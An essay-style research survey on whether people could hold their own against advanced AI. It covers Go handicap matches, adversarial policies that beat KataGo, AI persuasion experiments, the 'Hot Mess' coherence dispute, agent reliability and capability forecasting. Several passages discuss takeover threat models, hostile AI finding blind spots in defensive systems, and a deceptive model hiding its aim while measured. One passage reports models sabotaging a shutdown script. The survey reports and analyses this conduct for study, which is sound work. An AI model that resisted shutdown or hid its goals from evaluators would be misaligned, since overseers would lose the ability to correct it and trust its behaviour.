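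Two stones are worth roughly 18 points, and a computer estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99% when the last game began. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he had also been above 99% during the first game, then made one serious error in a corner and lost. He won the second game by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says he was repeatedly one misstep from losing his lead.

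Three games are very little evidence. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of the three only 2.8% of the time, so he was probably too pessimistic. But with a 30% chance per game, he would have won at least two 22% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

He also said KataGo's weakness might be that it is "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. In this way it is more like Stockfish than the Leela bots, and a version of KataGo trained to complicate lost positions might have beaten him.

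The match supports doubts that skill decides everything, as well as the idea that people can improve by using AI. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and the professional Park Jung-sang thought that even three stones would have been difficult if humans hadn't spent ten years learning from programs. Experts underestimated the human at Go, and the older estimate underestimated the machine at blitz chess, even though both games have fixed rules and a huge record of play. Any estimate of the head start that humanity would need against an AI is therefore likely to be much further off.

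### Blind spots in superhuman programs

A handicap compensates for a difference in skill, but a weaker player can also win without one by exploiting something the stronger player doesn't understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the example of a "fortress", in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through, and the other side can draw by shuffling its king back and forth. A person who has just learned the rules can recognize some fortresses that Stockfish and Leela still evaluate as winning for the side with extra pieces.

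Stockfish hardly ever loses a game because of this. Its rating is about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest human rating ever. According to a reader's comment on the post, programmers accept a change to Stockfish only if it passes tests in games against itself. Fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't been worth the extra complexity. The post argues that an AI could likewise win a fight for control of the future without being better than people at everything.

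In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a weakness in the Go program KataGo that they could reliably exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but they didn't use the network's weights. They started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

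The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, then trained another adversary against the corrected program.

The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. With 4,096 "visits" (steps of search) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

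The adversary is nevertheless a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, but it loses to amateurs itself. No set of Elo ratings can describe these three results, because Elo puts all players on a single scale and predicts that the higher-rated player will usually win. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones.

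In response, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from such positions, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They attacked each one with newly trained adversaries:

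| Defence | New adversary's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| The same defence, May 2024 network | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries | 42% at 65,536 visits |

The third defence replaced the type of neural network inside the program, but ring attacks beat that version too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing only against versions of itself.

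The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits, but the project's page *Iterated adversarial training* gives only 4% at 4,096 visits. Shin's victory two years later seems unrelated to such attacks, since the newspapers describe ordinary fights and a lead in territory.

This research gives some support to Lee and others who think people could hold their own, because it refutes the idea that a much stronger player must win every kind of game. But the attackers needed an unchanging copy of their opponent that they could play against as often as they liked. A company whose AI had turned against it might have such a copy, and might have time to practise if it acted early enough. However, the copy would be no use once the AI had learned something new or changed its own weights.

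The same weakness could also hurt humanity if people relied on AI systems for their defence. Those systems might have blind spots that a hostile AI could find by practising on stolen copies, and the hostile AI might not need to be more capable than they are.

### Persuasion

In a conversation, unlike in chess or Go, neither side can see everything that matters, such as what the other person believes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to.

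The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI models beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional fundraisers who canvass for charities by 5.9. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

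The researchers next gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. But its lead disappeared when the researchers matched its message length and reply time to the debaters', at about 50 words and about 90 seconds. Without these limits, it sent nearly 300 words in less than a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

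So the AI won by speed and volume, and at human speed its arguments were no better than the best debaters'. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that few real-world tasks depend on speed as much as chess does, but persuasion by text seems to be one that does. The experiment may exaggerate the AI's advantage, because the debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply, as a real campaigner could.

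A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. However, giving a few pence to charity is very different from handing over control of a laboratory.

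The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the changes last.

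The important result for Yudkowsky and Soares's side is that an AI with no body and no special knowledge of its listeners beat nearly every professional advantage the researchers could give its human rivals. It could also hold thousands of these conversations at once, which fits Karnofsky's scenario of a very large number of copies. But in a real struggle for public opinion, people could use AI persuaders too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then pass to whoever builds the systems, because the builders can decide which positions a model will refuse to argue for. If the builders didn't control their models, the models would in effect make that decision.

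The experiment also gave every persuader the same access to the audience and no way to stop the other side. In a conflict, governments could disconnect an AI from the networks it used, and listeners who knew it was hostile might not want to talk to it.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments are also closer to the real world, since nobody can list everything that might affect an election or a war. In Tetlock's studies, the best forecasters kept their lead for many months, but expertise stopped helping over longer periods, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that chance limits what a cleverer strategist can gain. But these studies only compared humans with other humans, and the forecasters could do nothing to make their predictions come true. A player with a plan can influence the outcome, so Leela doesn't need to foresee the mistake that will win it the game, as long as it keeps its opponent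 likely to make one.

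## Do models become more erratic as they become more capable?

Leela can win from behind because all its moves serve the same aim. A language model may not behave like that. If it gives a different wrong answer each time someone asks the same question, its errors are hard to foresee, but they don't serve a common aim. People who want to rely on AI systems and people who fear them therefore both need to know whether errors become more random as models improve.

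Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models become more erratic as they become more capable in *The Hot Mess of AI*, written in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities are generally less coherent. As evidence, he had four people list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions, five others rank them by intelligence, and six more rank them by how well each one's behaviour fitted a single goal. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the rankings were only impressions, and ranking by fit to a single goal favours entities too simple to have several.

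### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

To measure coherence in language models, Hägele and colleagues borrowed a distinction from statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a *bias*. One whose reading changes each time the same person steps on it has *variance*. Together they make up the average squared error:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes come entirely from variation between runs. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

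They collected at least 30 responses per question. In multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, for example, they showed a model ten different sets of example questions and collected three answers with each set. They also had agents fix bugs in real software, and asked models how they would react to situations such as a plan to disconnect them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models with public weights.

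Across these tests, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Larger models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. It also appeared in Gemma 3, another family with public weights, but not in Llama 3 on the same test.

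Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is suggestive, but the largest network had only about five million parameters. The training data also contained only the correct goal, so a network that ended up in the wrong place had failed at its task rather than pursued a different goal.

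Variance is easier to reduce than bias. Averaging E answers to the same question divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, which the researchers confirmed by combining up to 32 answers from o4-mini. This method suits exam questions better than actions, because an agent can't average an email with other versions after sending it. Raising the limit on models' reasoning also improved their accuracy, and it made errors slightly more coherent for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence was associated with unusually long reasoning on a particular question, not with a higher limit.

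### Why a better model can look less coherent

Suppose an agent attempts a task with one pass/fail test and passes in 70% of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of a perfect score. The bias² is 0.3², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. These add up to an error of 0.30, so the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7.

That is the same number as the pass rate, and it always will be on a single test. For any pass rate p below 1:

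error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent whose pass rate rises from 20% to 70% becomes more "incoherent" by this measure, even though it is more useful.

With several tests, the measure does contain more information, because it can separate two agents with the same accuracy. For example, two agents might each pass half of their runs on a pair of tests. If one always passes the first test and always fails the second, its error-incoherence is 0, while an agent that passes each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

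For each science question and each software bug, Hägele and colleagues split a model's runs into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer runs were much more incoherent. The pass rate therefore can't explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors. Across different questions, it would even tend to produce the opposite pattern, because models usually reason longer on questions they get wrong more often, and on a single test a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence.

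The comparison can't rule out another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify only a few of the answers to a question, while a long one can justify more. The spread of answers would then be a property of the question, whichever model attempted it. Under either explanation, the length of a run is of limited use for predicting whether its answer is wrong, because accuracy was similar in long and short runs.

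The comparisons between models of different sizes have a more serious problem, because larger models are more accurate and nobody held accuracy equal. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data and found that this alone could produce the reported trend. In the multiple-choice tests, the formula for the "average" answer gives nearly all the weight to whichever answer the model chose most often. If that answer is correct, the bias disappears and every error counts as variance, however rare errors are. Graham and colleagues made up some sets of nine answers and scored them with the original study's code:

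| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine thus appears less coherent than one that guesses.

Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures on the same data. These were the spread of the answers, how often two answers to a question differ, how often an answer departs from the model's usual one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell on the science questions.

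The two analyses can both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to four questions, making 40 errors, and slips on two others in four of the ten tries each, making 8 more. The large model always gives the same wrong answer to one question, making 10 errors, and slips on two others in three of the ten tries each, making 6 more. The large model changes its answer less often and makes a third as many errors, but slips make up 38% of its errors, compared with 17% of the small model's.

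A larger model's answers are easier to predict, but its remaining errors may not be. If a user listed the questions each model always gets wrong, the larger model's list would be shorter and would account for a smaller share of that model's errors.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the main arguments for human defeat would be weaker, because those arguments assume that AI systems have stable goals. This would especially affect Karnofsky's scenario, in which millions of AI copies share an aim.

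The paper by Hägele and colleagues includes an important exception. Bias can arise because a model doesn't follow its training objective, or because the objective doesn't match what the developers wanted. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful mismatch of this second kind, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer. But they worry that if an objective is badly specified, the bias from that mismatch would come to dominate as models become more capable, because every other kind of error would shrink. For example, an agent rewarded for ending customers' calls quickly might learn to hang up on difficult customers, and a more capable agent would do so more reliably.

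In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that the researchers' experiments can't support their conclusions about superintelligence. He points out that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the comparisons. He also describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would hardly ever err, but it would be extremely incoherent by the paper's definition, and he sees no reason for reassurance about its goals.

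Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be less worrying, since its bad behaviour probably wouldn't be consistent across copies or over time. He agreed that the effect of model size is complicated, but noted that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's summary. However, those two settings, the survey and the small networks, are further from real AI systems than the third. He also argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but make no meaningful effort to control how it divides into bias and variance. That answers a commenter who wondered how agents could be growing less coherent while companies train them for ever longer tasks.

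Another commenter defended the link between random errors and safety. A highly skilled system with the wrong goal would know the best way to reach it and rarely have reason to choose at random, so it should fail consistently. A high proportion of random errors is then some evidence that a system is not of this kind. RobertM answered that a deceptive system would appear "incoherent" but friendly while people were measuring it. This reply is strong because a system that hid its aim would avoid consistent misbehaviour in tests, and its remaining errors would be ordinary slips. Sohl-Dickstein is right that deliberate deception counts as bias in the paper's terms, but researchers can measure only the bias that a system displays.

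Variation can also be a sign of skill. A commenter notes that the best strategy in some games is to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player with a fixed habit soon starts losing. A perfect player of such a game would look erratic to anyone who expected a single correct move. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty, in which the opponent can foresee the result but not the moves.

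Part of the dispute was about wording. One of the paper's authors conceded in the discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence". *The "Hot Mess" Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that even the new term covers at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

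### Newer models on short questions

All the commercial models in the Hot Mess study date from 2025. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the much newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wanted to rule out two reasons a model might change its answer without being erratic.

Models can seem erratic because their instructions are ambiguous. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they had finished a series of problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the sabotage largely stopped once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, so the models may have read an unclear instruction in different ways. Models can also seem erratic because they are indifferent between the options. Researchers had tried to discover models' preferences by forcing them to choose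 which country's citizens to save, but when others added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked it every time.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether someone who has drunk four beers may drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the replies into positions, counting two replies as different positions only if no single speaker could sincerely hold both. Across the 16 models, the replies averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 replies were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

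These figures are reassuring for anyone who asks a chatbot for urgent advice. But Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. They also switched reasoning off in most of the models that have it and gave no model long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence.

The same test gave very different results for models with extra training on narrow data. Safety researchers often make such models to study how misaligned systems behave. When Graham and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 who it was, it took the same position 20 times out of 20. A version trained further on insecure code gave five incompatible identities, and it averaged about 2.4 positions per question across the whole test.

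That version had also become worse at school mathematics, so a general loss of ability might explain some of its inconsistency. But most of the altered models were as good at mathematics as the original, or nearly as good, and still gave contradictory answers more often. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics. Coherence therefore depends on training as well as capability, and a late round of training can damage it with little effect on a test of ability.

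### Agents that repeat the same job

An agent has many more chances to vary than a chatbot, because each step changes what it sees next. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated customer service for an airline, talking to customers and changing bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

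Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of an agent's confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Consistency of results stayed low. Agents often solved a task in one of their five runs and failed it in another. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of passing a task on each run has a 99.8% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs, but only a 17% chance of passing all five.

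This happened even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it. Small rounding differences remain, and they depend partly on how busy a provider's servers are. A second copy of an agent with the same settings therefore may not behave the same way.

Across repeated runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. A coding agent might write the tests before changing the program in one run and after changing it in the next. The cost of a run was also hard to predict, particularly on GAIA.

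Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Their measure of consistency may also contribute, since an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 5% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.81 to 0, and it returns to 0.81 only when the success rate reaches 95%.

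Agents' calibration, or how well their confidence matched their actual success, improved more clearly than their consistency. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, though, all the agents were badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had begun to improve.

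Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose from a low level on τ-bench but did not rise on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Keeping only the runs in which an agent was most confident hardly raised accuracy on τ-bench for most models, and raised it modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. With 26 tasks, small differences between models on τ-bench may be due to chance.

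A company could use a well-calibrated agent's confidence to decide how many staff it needs to correct mistakes. But if the agent's discrimination is poor, the company would still have to check every piece of work to find the mistakes.

### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether models that can solve hard problems also get easy ones right, as people usually expect. They compared older and newer members of several model families, including GPT and Llama. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger models, which had more training to follow instructions, had no range of easy questions that they could answer without making errors.

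Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Their successors were more accurate, but they were also more likely to give a wrong answer that sounded sensible, and people checking the answers frequently missed these errors. The newer models were less sensitive to how a question was worded, although wording still had some effect.

More recent results suggest that part of this has improved. In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, and varied the setting, for instance by adding a threat, a compliment or an expert's opinion. All 16 models kept to one position on at least 17 of the questions, and half did so on all 20. The test measured consistency, so a model could pass it by repeating a common myth.

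Small changes do more harm in longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well when a tool failed or returned data in a new format, but rewording the instructions could still lower their success. For several models, rewording had a larger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent has only a few sensible next steps, whereas an agent on the open web may misread a sentence and then pursue a completely different search.

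The main concern in 2024 was whether people could predict where a model would fail, but none of these later tests asked them to. The evidence that users predict this poorly comes from older models. Today's models make fewer mistakes on simple questions, so users will be wrong less often overall, but they may be no better at guessing which answers to doubt.

### Outside predictors and a model's view of itself

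Outside predictors can partly anticipate how a model will perform, which users find difficult. But the predictor that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built on their 18 scales was less accurate on new benchmarks, mainly for models trained to reason step by step. This is discouraging because developers have moved towards such models.

The simpler predictors in *PredictaBoard* were of little use to anyone who needed a low error rate. A more accurate model makes a low error rate easier to reach, even if the predictor doesn't improve. It also improves the Brier score, as with the car that seldom fails but does so at random. Better scores for newer models are therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned to predict where they fail.

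A model has to know something about itself to predict its own behaviour. Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied were badly overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues measured better calibration, which is an advance, but their agents gave an opinion after finishing the work, when they had more information.

Predicting its own character may be harder for a model than predicting a test result. Earlier researchers had reported that models trained on insecure code could describe their own new tendencies, for example by rating the security of the code they write. Graham and colleagues instead used an open question, asking their insecure-code model whether it differed from a standard AI assistant. One reply correctly mentioned a readiness to produce malware. Another claimed that its makers had designed it to write romantic stories. Most replies were vague, neither as accurate as the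 first nor as absurd as the second. Ordinary models describe themselves much more consistently, though not necessarily accurately.

### Where prediction gets easier

Much of this evidence fits a simple account of how an agent learns a task. Its result is easy to predict when it nearly always fails, and again when it nearly always succeeds. In between, it passes through a stage where it succeeds about half the time, and nobody can predict the result better than a coin toss without knowing something about the particular run. Each new generation of models becomes reliable at some tasks and reaches this middle stage on others.

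On this account, people who give an agent the same work year after year should find its results easier to predict over time, but they may notice no improvement if they move on to harder work as soon as the agent can sometimes do it.

This account doesn't fit every case. It implies that agents should be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty, but Rabanser and colleagues didn't find this on GAIA. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easy tasks to the hard ones, depending on the model. GAIA is a weak test of the account because it has only three levels of difficulty, each containing many different tasks. Still, users clearly can't predict how consistent an agent will be from a label such as "medium" alone.

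So far, greater capability has helped most with predicting models' average performance and their answers to short, clear questions. Newer agents estimate their overall success rate better, and they also broke the airline's rules less often on τ-bench. Predicting which attempts will fail has improved much less, and hardly at all on GAIA. As models stop making their habitual mistakes, the remaining errors may be harder to list in advance.

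Predicting a model's actions probably becomes harder, because a model that knows several good ways to do a job can choose a different one each time. This matters little to someone who only needs the right refund to reach the right customer, but it matters a great deal to an auditor who has to approve each step, or to someone monitoring the model who hopes to recognise a dangerous plan from its first steps.

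## Can the abilities of the next model be forecast?

Before training a larger model, a developer usually measures smaller models it has already trained, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve to the planned size. This method predicts one quantity, the loss, very well.

### Scaling laws and GPT-4

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this one:

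L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, b is a negative number, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. If b were −0.1, for example, ten times as much computing power would cut the rest of the loss by about 21%, and ten thousand times as much would cut it by about 60%.

OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

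A model's loss doesn't show whether it can write a working program, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in training compute, and extended that curve from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted the exercises into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

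OpenAI left out the 15 hardest exercises. It could put an exercise on the curve only if small models solved it at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate the logarithm of a pass rate too low to measure. The method therefore can't forecast performance on exercises that small models never solve, which is where a new ability would appear.

Trends in smaller models could also mislead. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI's forecasts are still good evidence because it made them in advance. However, the company chose which ones to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise because it didn't disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute.

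### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a similar design and several times as much training compute.

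Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps were a "mirage" created by the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's errors are independent, its chance of a correct answer is its accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
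| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement from 50% to 70% looks like almost no progress, while a later rise from 90% to 99% looks like a breakthrough. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly would score zero on a 200-question test about four times out of five.

The jump still matters to users, since a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. But anyone who had tracked accuracy per token could have predicted it with a precise enough forecast. For an answer of 10 tokens, a forecaster who expected 97% accuracy per token when the true figure was 99% would predict a success rate of 74% instead of 90%. For an answer of 100 tokens, the same error would give a forecast of 5% when the true rate was 37%. Forecasting success on longer tasks therefore requires much more accurate forecasts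 of the steps.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, but they couldn't predict from the loss at what size the score would jump. They also pointed out that sudden gains occur on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string that must match exactly.

Some thresholds don't depend on scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. That refutes the claim that every jump is an artifact of scoring. Someone who knew the minimum could forecast the jump exactly, but for most practical tasks nobody knows the threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, adds that models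 trained in the same way from different random starting points can fall into two separate groups by performance on a task. Then even a perfect forecaster could give only the odds that the next model would be in the better group.

The model size at which an ability appears can also change. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues cite, extra training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Soon afterwards, other researchers got the benefit from smaller models of a different design. A forecast of how much computing power an ability needs may therefore be too high once someone finds a better method.

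### Why exam scores stay hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice questions have also been hard to forecast, even though these questions avoid the problem of long answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty through each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

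The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write. This probability rises quite regularly with computing power. It is then compared with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer, which follow no such pattern. Suppose a larger model raises the correct answer from 2% to 4% but raises a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model is twice as likely to write the correct answer, but when choosing between the two, it now picks the wrong one.

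Schaeffer and colleagues tested how closely computing power correlated with the logarithm of the correct answer's probability on a set of grade-school science questions. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That proportion fell to 40% when they counted only the probability shared among the listed answers, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. Using the Brier score instead of right-or-wrong marking hardly helped. They suggest researchers may need scaling laws for the wrong answers as well.

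Average performance may be more predictable than earlier work suggested. Many earlier forecasts used the training budget to predict the probability of the correct answer, then used that probability to predict accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead predicts accuracy directly from the budget, and finds that accuracy scales predictably on several popular benchmarks. Its formula also allows for different ratios of training data to model size.

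These forecasts cover only the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train a model further to follow instructions, reason or use tools. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this further training can produce large differences between models with similar computing budgets. The study therefore estimates roughly the best performance that developers reach with a given budget, rather than typical performance. This estimate is more useful to anyone worried about a dangerous ability because it is closer to what a skilled developer could get out of the next model.

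### Trends since 2024

People outside AI companies seldom know the training budget of the next model, so they mostly forecast its abilities by extending trends over time. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason step by step, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year.

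A simple test is to draw a straight line through two early scores. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The line through them reaches 162.4 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. This match makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the scores come from a later table and a different pair of models would give a slightly different line. But the line was also close almost three months later, giving 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September, which Epoch first scored at 167.

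The next record fits the line less well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about five points above the line and more than four months earlier than the line predicted. They call it just one data point. Epoch had also changed how it calculates scores, but for models stronger than GPT-4 this moved scores by only about a point on average.

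An earlier change of pace would have made a forecast from June 2024 inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 that month. Adding 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without step-by-step reasoning, would have given a prediction of 142 for June 2026, about 20 points too low.

Scores on single benchmarks have moved much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI agents in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, while the record on Epoch's index rose by only four points over the same months. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. It also scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which included features OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers, so forecasting the score would have required forecasting the software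 too.

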